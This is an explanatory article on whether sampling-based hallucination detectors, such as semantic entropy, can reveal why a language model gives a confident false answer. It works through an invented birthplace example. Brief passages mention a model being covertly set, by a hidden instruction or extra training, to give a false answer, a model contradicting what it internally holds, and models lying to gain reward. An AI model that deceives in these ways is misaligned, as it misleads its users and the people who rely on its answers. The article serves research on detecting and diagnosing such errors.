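# Can output-based hallucination detectors identify the internal cause of a confident falsehood?

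## What counts as the cause of a false answer

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers tend to be fluent whether or not they are true, and a fluent answer that is factually false is called a hallucination. Some hallucination detectors use only the model's output. They sample several answers to the same question, or ask the model to rate its confidence, and flag answers that look uncertain. Whether such a detector can also identify what went wrong inside the model depends on what "cause" means.

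In an invented example, a user asks a model where the composer Livia Sarteno was born. Sarteno was born in Genoa, but the model answers "Turin", and it gives the same answer when the user asks again in nine new conversations. The false answer could have at least five different causes.

- The model never learned the fact. Nothing in its weights, the numbers that training fixes, links Sarteno with Genoa, and Turin is merely a likely city for an Italian composer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of one Brenda Johnston, whose birthplace a model without the relevant knowledge may complete as "Portland".
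- The model learned a false fact. Some web page had the birthplace wrong, and training stored the error. Weights can certainly hold falsehoods. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, edited single layers of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to replace true facts with false ones. At one layer the edits raised the probability of the false answer by 99% of the greatest possible rise, on average.
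- The model stored the right fact but did not retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compare such facts to lost keys. A model may state correctly that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when someone asks which band played its first gig there.
- A stronger association won. Sarteno conducted in Turin for thirty years, and her name turns up beside that city far more often than beside Genoa. Cheang and colleagues' example is Barack Obama: training text pairs him with Chicago so often that a model may give Chicago as his birthplace.
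- Somebody set the model to say it. A hidden instruction, or an extra round of training, makes the model answer "Turin" where it would otherwise answer "Genoa".

The candidate causes can overlap. A model that never learned the birthplace may fall back on the association with Turin, and a planted instruction may work by disrupting retrieval. Published classifications also divide the causes differently. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses an older distinction between dishonesty, where an answer departs from what the model internally "believes", and mere non-truthfulness. It counts a wrong answer as dishonest whenever the model has the right one, so a planted lie and an accidental retrieval failure fall in the same category.

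Three separate questions about the Sarteno answer are easy to confuse: whether it is false, whether the model is uncertain about it, and which computation produced it. A reference work settles whether it is false. The model's uncertainty depends on how its probability is spread over the possible answers, which repeated sampling can estimate. One such estimate is semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

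Two small trials show that false answers can differ in how uncertain the model is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. They also asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials the model answered only "2" or "3", although the correct answer is one. All of these answers are false, but the dates varied more than the counts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that scoring for correctness groups confident errors with hesitant ones, so standard evaluations miss this difference.

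Knowing that a model was confident in a false answer doesn't identify the computation that produced it. *HACK* classifies hallucinations by whether the model is certain and whether it knows the right answer, which gives four kinds, two of them confident. In one, the model has the right answer in its weights but contradicts it. In the other, it lacks the right answer and has either memorised a wrong one or made one up. If a model wrongly answers "Turin" ten times, the error could be either kind.

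### Training causes and the moment of answering

"Why did the model say Turin?" can also be a question about how the model came to be the way it is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the most developed answer of that sort. Falsehoods in the training data are part of it, but they prove that a model would make errors even if every training text were true. Their proof compares writing a valid text with the supposedly easier job of judging whether a text is valid. Any language model can do the judging, if one counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The theorem then reads

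err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_iiv is its error rate as a judge, on a test made half of valid texts and half of random errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from those of the training text. For birthdays both corrections are small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern predicts a birthday, so the judging error is large, and the writing error must be large too. In a simplified setting the hallucination rate is at least roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from its first training stage should get at least 20% of them wrong. Capitals of countries appear again and again, and models rarely miss them.

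Later training could teach a model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring stands in the way, because most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly every question, and more than three quarters of its answers are wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors.

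All this explains why a model errs at a certain rate on a certain class of question, but not how a particular model produced a particular false answer. The 2025 version of the argument explicitly does not depend on the model being a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share. The result is therefore general, but it cannot identify any step in a transformer's computation. The same flaw in training can also lead to a false answer through different computations. For example, careless web pages about Sarteno might leave a false birthplace in the weights, or only a strong link between her and Turin. In the sense that matters for detectors, the internal cause of a false answer is the step in the model's computation that, if changed, would have changed that answer.

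### How a model gets from a question to a city

A transformer first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer two components add something to every vector. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and it is the only component that moves information between positions. An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the vector for token i after layer ℓ as

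x_i^ℓ = x_i^(ℓ−1) + a_i^ℓ + m_i^ℓ

that is, the old vector plus the attention output plus the MLP output. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay as training left them. Facts that the weights hold, as opposed to facts that the prompt supplies, make up the model's parametric knowledge.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. Each token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T), so lowering the temperature makes the top token more likely. Suppose "Turin" scores 4 points above "Genoa" and no other city comes close. At temperature 1, "Turin" has a probability of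 about 98%, and the chance of ten Turins in ten draws is about 83%. At temperature 0.5 that chance is above 99%. At temperature 0 the model always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Repetition therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses, and Calderon and colleagues sample at temperature 1, while *HACK* samples at 0.5. Repetition does show that "Turin" had a comfortable lead after the last layer, but a lead of 4 points can come about in many ways.

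Geva and colleagues traced much of the process by which language models recall correct answers. For each of two models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", completed with "Apple". Recall took place in three steps.

First, the early layers enrich the subject by adding related information to the vector at the last token of "Beats Music". When Geva and colleagues translated such vectors back into words, close to half of the top 50 tokens were plausible attributes of the subject. Switching off the early MLP blocks cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

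Next, information travels to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Information about the relation ("is owned by") arrives before information about the subject. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%.

Finally, attention blocks in the upper layers extract the attribute the relation specifies, and "Apple" ranks above everything else associated with Beats Music. Geva and colleagues saw this extraction in about 70% of cases, so the account is incomplete even for correct answers.

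If the model never learned Sarteno's birthplace, enrichment has nothing useful to add. If it learned a false one, every step may run just as it does for a true fact. A retrieval failure would occur in the second or third step, which is probably also where a stronger association overrides the correct one. These are only expectations, because Geva and colleagues did not study any wrong answers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the analysis on several model families. They found that in models based on Qwen, an open Chinese family, the earliest attention blocks contribute more to recall than the MLP blocks do. A fault that occurs in an MLP block of one model may therefore occur in an attention block of another, although the models they discuss in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

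### Probes, interventions and AUROC

A probe, one of three common tools in this research, is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For example, they might record the activations at the last token of 1,000 answers, half of them right and half wrong, and fit a weighted sum of those activations that is high for the wrong answers. If the sum is also high for new wrong answers, the activations carry information about error. However, Naseem (2026) notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that an accurate probe does not show that the model uses this information in its later computation.

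In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations to see whether the output changes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses grammar to illustrate the most common type, activation patching. After "The manager", a model should give "is" a higher probability than "are", and after "The managers" it should do the reverse. The researcher runs the plural prompt, saves the activation of one component, and pastes it into a run on the singular prompt. If "are" is now more likely than "is", that component carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Other interventions include blocking attention, as Geva and colleagues did, and steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations.

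AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In the sixth, the wrong answer scores 0.2 and the right one 0.5. A detector that looks for disagreement would give a repeated "Turin" a similarly low score. Because AUROC measures how well a detector separates false answers from true ones, a detector could reach 1 without indicating what caused any of the falsehoods.

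### Testing a claimed cause

An engineer might claim that the model answered "Turin" because of Sarteno's long association with the city. We can test this claim by checking whether the evidence distinguishes this cause from other possible causes, whether the claim predicts the effect of an intervention, and whether it leads to the right repair.

Two possible causes that predict the same ten answers usually predict different answers to some other prompt, so telling them apart requires finding that prompt. To separate facts a model never learned from facts it fails to retrieve, Calderon and colleagues give the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. A fact counts as encoded if the model gets it right in most of its eight attempts on at least one of two tasks of this kind. It counts as known only if the model also passes four ordinary questions, which vary the wording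 and the direction. Across 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. When a model makes a confident error about something in Wikipedia, there is therefore less reason than it may seem to assume by default that it never learned the fact. Calderon and colleagues found this without reading any activations, which supports the use of behavioural evidence. But they needed new prompts, and more samples of the old prompt would not have helped.

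Cheang and colleagues separate ignorance from association by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how far the output probabilities shift. If the shift exceeds the average for correct answers, they class the error as driven by an association with the subject. This cut-off is a convention. The method also does not separate a stored falsehood from a stronger association, because a false birthplace that the model had memorised would presumably depend on the name "Sarteno" as well.

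The test closest to the definition of an internal cause is whether it correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. *HACK* uses this test to check how it sorts questions into known ones, which a model answered correctly in all six attempts, and unknown ones, which it never got right. Simhi and colleagues reworded the prompts for the known questions until some produced errors, then steered the model towards activations typical of correct answers. If the sorting is sound, steering should help mainly on questions whose answers the model knows. On trivia questions, it corrected about 13–21% of errors on known facts and 5–7% of errors on unknown ones. This gap supports the sorting for the group, but it is weak evidence about any single answer, because roughly four in five errors on known facts remained after steering.

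A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the cause lies where the researcher intervened. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter model in which a probe had picked out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) as the location of truthfulness. The best possible edit at those heads made the model about as truthful as retraining across all its attention layers did, but the best possible edit at 16 random heads often worked just as well. When they edited single heads, five of the 24 they tried were enough on their own. *HACK* picks the heads it steers in much the same way, so its result is evidence that the right answer was somewhere in the weights, but not of where the error arose. Failed interventions can mislead as well. In Mueller's example, two children each throw a rock at a bottle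 at the same moment, and taking away either rock alone would not save the bottle. Neural networks have a lot of redundancy, and some have backup components that take over when another fails, so a component can help to produce "Turin" even though removing it alone changes nothing. To be convincing, an intervention should therefore work at the supposed cause and fail at other places where the researcher tried equally hard.

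The test that matters most in practice is what repairs the error. A model that lacks a fact needs an outside source or should abstain, while a model that has the fact may only need a better prompt. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) added an instruction to be factual and precise before questions whose answers the model knew and questions whose answers it did not. Depending on the model and the setting, the instruction fixed 9–51% of errors where the model had the knowledge and 1–3% where it did not. Some of this gap comes from the design, since a change of prompt had caused the errors on known facts, but the gap is still far too large to ignore. Calderon and colleagues find a similar effect in stronger models, where reasoning before answering recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model has encoded but cannot recall directly.

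A correct diagnosis of "Turin" should let the engineer choose the type of repair: a reference source, a reworded question, a corrected fact or the removal of an instruction. Choosing which layer to edit is a separate problem. Hase and colleagues used a standard tracing method to find the layers where each of 652 facts seemed to reside in GPT-J, then edited each fact at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Some layers were good places to edit regardless of where the fact appeared to be.

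## How detectors based on outputs work

The best-known detector that uses only a model's output scores questions by their semantic entropy. It is based on the idea that a model that makes up an answer will probably make up a different one if asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested this measure on six open models and GPT-4 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

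### Semantic entropy step by step

To score the question about Livia Sarteno's birthplace, the detector first samples about ten answers at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues also sample one answer at temperature 0.1, which they treat as the model's best attempt, and mark only that answer right or wrong.

The detector then groups the sampled answers by meaning, since "Turin" and "She was born in Turin" differ only in wording. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning neither could be true while the other was false. A second language model checks for entailment. It is given the question along with each answer, because "Turin" alone is not a claim. The detector compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

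Next, the detector estimates each group's share of the probability, p, and computes the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over the groups. In the simplest version, p is just the fraction of the samples that fall in the group. Ten answers about Sarteno might come out like this:

- Five name Turin, three name Milan and two name Genoa. H is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03.
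- Nine name Turin and one names Genoa. H is 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33.
- All ten name Turin. The only share is 1, and since ln 1 is 0, H is 0.

With ten samples, the highest possible value is ln 10 (about 2.30), reached when no two answers agree. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai would score ln 3 (about 1.10).

The last step is to flag the question if its entropy exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the first set of answers and pass the other two, including the set in which all ten answers are false. A lower threshold catches more errors but also rejects more correct answers, so the right choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is to the user. All answers to a question share its score. In the first set, "Turin" and "Genoa" both have a score of 1.03, although one of them is right.

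Mistakes in the grouping change the score. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the detector put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Grouping answers that differ in meaning makes the entropy too low. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the researchers' group at Oxford, describes a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, for which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer.

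The full version of the method estimates p from token probabilities instead of counts. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A group's share is the sum of its answers' probabilities, rescaled so that all the shares add up to 1. Since longer answers have smaller products, Farquhar and colleagues replace the product with the geometric mean. For example, an answer whose four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 has a product of 0.32 but a geometric mean of 0.75. They concede that this correction has little theoretical justification. The version that only counts samples, which they call discrete semantic entropy, needs only text and performed about as well. They used it for GPT-4, whose interface did not provide token probabilities when they ran the experiments.

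OATML considers about five sampled answers enough in practice, and estimates that generating them and comparing their meanings takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reduces the number of samples by starting from a prior estimate of how the probability is spread over meanings and updating it with each new answer. The detector stops sampling once its estimate of the entropy is precise enough. It matched the AUROC of the original method with 59% of the samples. Other researchers avoid the sampling by training probes to predict semantic entropy from activations.

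### Scoring longer texts

A biography makes many claims, and two samples of it may differ only because one begins with the subject's family and the other with her career, so Farquhar and colleagues score each claim separately. A language model splits the text into claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that it could answer. For "Sarteno was born in Turin", one might be "In which city was Livia Sarteno born?" The original model answers each question three times, and the detector computes the discrete semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim. The claim's score is the average over the six questions. If every answer to five of the questions is Turin and the sixth question's set splits three to one, the sixth has an entropy of 0.56 and the claim's score is 0.56 divided by 6, or about 0.09.

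The researchers tested semantic entropy on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. They checked the 150 claims by hand and judged 45 to be false. Semantic entropy separated false claims from true ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of the method's mistakes came from questions that missed the point of the claim. GPT-4 also declined to answer some questions. If more than half the answers contained a word or phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set the entropy to its maximum.

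### Other detectors and the access they need

SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, also compares samples, but it scores an answer one sentence at a time. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a common version. A small model trained to recognise entailment estimates the probability that each sampled response contradicts the sentence, and the sentence's score is the average of these probabilities. If four samples give 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.5.

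The method needs neither token probabilities nor a reference work, but how well it works depends on the subject. In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of this family on biographies and on 998 problems from a mathematics competition for American school students. The detectors did well on the biographies. On the mathematics problems, they caught wrong solutions but often failed to recognise correct ones. Solutions are hard to compare because two may share most of their steps but reach different answers, or reach the same answer by almost entirely different steps.

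The scores that need the least computation use the token probabilities of a single answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in the model's greedy answer and found that this average partly separated right answers from wrong ones. They used the average rather than the total because harder questions often need longer answers. Such scores mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about how to phrase it. They also require token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) covers models up to GPT-5 but computes this type of score only for the open models.

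Kadavath and colleagues also proposed P(True). The model answers a question, then sees the question again with its own answer and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability of "(A)" is the score. When the prompt contained no worked examples, typical answers scored close to 50%, which made the score of little use. Adding 20 examples improved the calibration. On tasks with short answers, it also helped to show the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them. P(True) requires the probability of only one token. A user who can't see token probabilities can approximate it by asking the true-or-false question many times and counting the "(A)" replies, as Farquhar and colleagues did with GPT-4.

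Stated confidence requires the least access to the model. When prompted, the model gives a confidence rating along with its answer, such as "Confidence: 0.78". Wang and Zhang warn that this number may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's actual uncertainty, and that it can change with the wording of the prompt.

Some newer methods, such as DiNCo, combine several of these scores. DiNCo has the model rate its confidence in each of several competing answers. Suppose the model rates Turin at 0.9 and Genoa at 0.8. Sarteno cannot have been born in both, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by the sum of the two ratings, which gives about 0.53. It then averages this figure with a measure of sampling consistency. If every sample names Turin, the consistency is 1 and the final confidence is about 0.76, lower than both the original rating and the consistency score.

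| Detector | What it measures | Access | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of sampled answers over meanings | Text and token probabilities | About 5–10 samples, plus comparisons |
| Discrete semantic entropy | The same, estimated from counts | Text | About 5–10 samples, plus comparisons |
| SelfCheckGPT | Contradictions between a sentence and other samples | Text | Several samples, plus comparisons |
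| Token-probability score | Probability of the answer as worded | Token probabilities | One answer |
| P(True) | Probability that the model labels its answer true | Probability of one token | One answer and one follow-up, or more with extra samples |
| Stated confidence | A rating that the model writes | Text | One answer |

Each of these detectors produces a score for a question, an answer or a claim, but no label for the cause of a falsehood, so any diagnosis would have to come from how high or low the score is.

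### The 2024 evaluation in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues' main test used six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from five collections (trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics), giving 30 combinations of task and model. GPT-4 judged whether each answer agreed with the reference answer.

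Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, which means that it rated a right answer as more suspect than a wrong one about one time in five. P(True) reached 0.698. Naive entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, reached 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning made a substantial difference. The fourth method, embedding regression, reached 0.687, but it is a probe on the model's final activations and not an output-based detector. It did worse when the test questions came from a different collection than its training questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples.

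The test counted every wrong answer, whatever its cause. Some were consistent errors that the researchers did not expect semantic entropy to detect, so they describe their results as a lower bound on how well it detects the arbitrary errors it is meant for. They also argue that arbitrary errors must be common, because embedding regression can detect other kinds of error as well and yet scored lower. This inference is weak, because a simple classifier trained on 400 examples could score poorly for many reasons. The researchers also left out the reference passages that accompany some of the questions, partly to induce arbitrary errors, so the proportion of such errors in their test is a poor guide to the proportion in ordinary use.

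### Results on newer models

Later benchmarks use different questions as well as different models, so their figures should not be read as a trend, but they do show that semantic entropy no longer has a clear lead. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.741 with ten samples per question, and stated confidence had 0.745 with one sample. Semantic entropy was still somewhat better for deciding which questions to refuse, as measured by accuracy on the remaining questions. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True) improved with model size and suggested that it might catch up. The result for stated confidence, another form of self-assessment, fits that suggestion.

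Pandey and colleagues' own detector also needs no extra samples. It counts expressions of doubt in the reasoning, such as "maybe", and compares them with signs of checking, such as "let me verify". Combined with stated confidence, this gave an AUROC of 0.790. About a quarter of the 5,455 reasoning texts contained no expression of doubt, and 96% of the answers in that group were correct. The researchers reviewed the 54 answers in the group that the benchmarks marked wrong, attributed most to faulty answer keys, formatting problems or ambiguous questions, and found only eight genuine errors. Confident errors were thus rare in this test, but it is unclear how far this applies to open questions, where a model has no list of options to choose from.

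*BEACON* (2026) reports much lower figures for the older methods, with 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for an approximation of SelfCheckGPT. Its own detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other features, reached 0.825 in its best run. Both *BEACON* and *SELFDOUBT* introduce a rival method, and researchers who propose a new method have little reason to optimize the older ones. Semantic entropy may fail altogether on very small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that it gave higher suspicion scores to correct answers than to wrong ones on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, although the study covers only 600 responses.

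Wang and Zhang compared 24 existing detection methods, without proposing one of their own, on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two sizes of Qwen3. No method was best under every condition, but hybrid methods and methods that compare several candidate answers did well under most. Someone choosing a detector therefore has good reason to test a few on their own questions rather than assume that semantic entropy is the strongest.

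Sampling does seem to work better than asking the model for its confidence when the user wants a calibrated score, one where, for example, answers with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested five commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the large majority of cases, the frequency of the most common answer was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

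Using the same samples to choose a model's most common answer and to measure its frequency tends to overstate that frequency. If a model is equally likely to answer "Turin" and "Genoa", whichever comes up more often in ten samples will have an average share of about 62%, not 50%. Wang and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing the answer with one set of samples and measuring its frequency in another. They point out that even a perfect estimate of the frequency measures only agreement, and a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample.

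### What the authors of semantic entropy claimed

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model is given the same prompt repeatedly, asking for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

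They expressly exclude errors that a model learned from bad data, such as common misconceptions, as well as lies in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. They believe these errors have a similar "symptom" to confabulation but different mechanisms, and that grouping them all together is unhelpful. OATML adds that these errors need different solutions.

The authors do not claim that semantic entropy can tell these mechanisms apart. Confabulation describes behaviour, so anyone with a reference work and enough samples can check whether an answer fits the description, whereas the excluded errors are defined by their causes. Low entropy is consistent with any of those errors and with a correct answer.

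In their discussion, Farquhar and colleagues describe the errors they detect as "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge", but their experiments don't establish this. They measured whether answers varied and whether they were wrong, but not whether the model's weights encoded the fact. In their own example, a model that sometimes names the right drug target may well have learned it. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have encoded, and such a failure could plausibly make a model's answers vary.

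A model's answers can vary without indicating a fault. Two years before the *Nature* paper, Kadavath and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a model gives consistent answers when it knows something and diverse ones when it doesn't. They drew 200 answers to each question and estimated the entropy over exact sequences of tokens, without grouping them by meaning. On trivia questions, the entropy was lower on average when the model was right. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, entropy predicted correctness less well as the models grew. The larger models solved harder problems, but they often wrote many different correct programs for the same problem. They concluded that the entropy of the answers is not a robust measure of whether a model knows something, especially for larger models.

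Grouping by meaning solves part of this problem, since two programs that do the same thing can count as one answer if the judge recognises them as equivalent. It does not help when a question has several right answers. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite number (one divisible by a smaller number other than 1) between 1 and 100, of which there are 74. A model that knows them all could give ten different correct answers, and its semantic entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate uncertainty due to limited knowledge from uncertainty inherent in the data.

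Consistency is also an imperfect sign of knowledge because training can make a model's answers more consistent without teaching it any facts. Kadavath and colleagues examined a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that rewards answers people prefer. Its probabilities were badly calibrated, apparently because this training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. Most chatbots go through similar training, so if one answers "Turin" ten times out of ten, some of that consistency may come from this training rather than from anything the model has learned about Sarteno.

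## What a set of sampled answers can reveal in principle

Suppose an engineer has ten answers of "Turin" and asks the model for a thousand more to learn whether it never knew Sarteno's birthplace or whether her association with Turin overrode what it knew. The extra answers would give a better estimate of how often the model says "Turin", but they might not help the engineer find the cause. Statisticians call this a problem of identification. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term "identifiability" in 1949 to separate errors caused by too few observations from limits that remain even with infinitely many. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines a quantity as identifiable from an observation if only one value of the quantity is compatible with that observation. Here the quantity is the internal cause, and the best possible observation is the exact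 probability of every answer.

### The argument and its premises

The case against diagnosing a cause from samples is short:

- A sampling detector's verdict depends only on answers drawn from the model's answer distribution for one prompt.
- Two different internal causes can produce the same answer distribution for that prompt.
- Therefore no such detector can separate those two causes, however many answers it draws.

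If missing knowledge and a strong association both make the model say "Turin" 98% of the time and "Genoa" 2% of the time, any particular set of ten answers, or of a million, is equally likely under either cause. A detector that attributed the falsehood to the association in 60% of the cases where that was the cause would also do so in 60% of the cases caused by missing knowledge. Santos-Grueiro (2026) makes the same point in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* about tests of whether a model follows its developers' norms. When two hypotheses about a model predict the same distribution over everything a test records, no rule based on that record can distinguish them.

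The premise that detectors use only sampled answers holds for discrete semantic entropy. Access to token probabilities makes little difference, since they give directly what the samples would estimate. P(True) is different because it adds a follow-up question, and the model's answers to that question may depend on the cause of the falsehood even if its original answers do not.

Some methods use information that the answer distribution doesn't contain, such as the raw scores that a transformer turns into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so lowering every score by 7 would leave the distribution unchanged, and no amount of sampling could detect it. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) averages the raw scores of the tokens in the sampled answers, on the theory that higher scores indicate better training on the subject. The paper tests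 this on questions for which all of a model's answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is always 0 on such questions, so its AUROC is 0.5, while the raw scores reached 0.59–0.67. This is a modest improvement in detecting whether the answers were wrong, not why they were wrong. The method also requires raw scores, whereas an output-based detector has only text and probabilities.

A sampled answer may include an explanation, but semantic entropy keeps only the grouping by meaning. A model misled by an association might mention Sarteno's thirty years of conducting in Turin, while a model that was guessing might mention nothing in particular. The argument still applies to complete texts, but it then requires two causes to match in everything the model writes, which is much less likely than matching only in the city named. However, the model can make up the explanation as well as the birthplace.

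Different internal causes can in principle produce the same output probabilities, because any two computations that end in the same final vector give the same probabilities for the next token. Real causes will seldom produce exactly the same probabilities, but ten samples cannot reveal a small difference. Only experiments can show how closely the probabilities match when actual errors have different causes.

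The premise does not imply that every pair of causes produces matching answers. In Basse and Bojinov's framework, a quantity can be identifiable from one observation but not from another. For example, if the square of a number is 0, the number must be 0, but if the square is 4, the number could be 2 or −2. Similarly, a single memorised falsehood would be hard to reconcile with ten answers that name ten different cities, but if all ten named Turin, several causes would remain possible. Even then, the observation can rule out some causes or make some more likely than others.

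### What agreement says about the cause

Some invented figures show how much agreement can reveal. Suppose 80% of a model's false answers about birthplaces come from missing knowledge and 20% from a learned association. All ten samples agree in 15% of the cases with missing knowledge and in 75% of the cases with an association. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an association after full agreement is

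(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.15 / 0.27 ≈ 0.56

Agreement raises the probability that an association caused the error from 20% to 56%. Any disagreement lowers it to 0.05/0.73, or about 7%. Sampled answers can therefore be useful evidence about the cause, for example in deciding which errors to investigate first. But an engineer who blamed an association for every unanimous error would be wrong 44% of the time.

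The result depends heavily on the starting figures. If associations caused only 5% of the errors, the probability after full agreement would be about 21%. The agreement rates matter just as much, and the engineer can't get them from the samples alone. Someone has to measure them on errors whose cause is known by other means, as some researchers have begun to do.

Suppose that a hidden instruction can also cause these errors, and that it produces full agreement 75% of the time, as the association does. Associations now account for 15% of the errors and hidden instructions for 5%, with missing knowledge still at 80%. After full agreement, the association has a probability of 0.1125/0.27, or about 42%, and the instruction has 0.0375/0.27, or about 14%. Both are more likely than they were before the engineer saw any samples, but the association is still three times as likely as the instruction.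 Agreement cannot change that ratio because both causes produce it at the same rate, so changing it would take evidence that they produce at different rates.

Full agreement among ten samples is also limited evidence of certainty. An answer with a probability of 0.95 appears in all ten samples about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and an answer with a probability of 0.8 does so about 11% of the time. More samples can help distinguish causes that give the answer different probabilities. Suppose missing knowledge gave "Turin" a probability of 0.95 and an association gave it 0.99. Ten samples would be unanimous about 60% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, so unanimity would be only weak evidence for the association. A hundred samples would be unanimous about 0.6% and 37% of the time, so unanimity would be strong evidence for the association. If both causes gave "Turin" a probability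 of 0.95, a hundred samples would estimate that probability more precisely but would not help identify the cause.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

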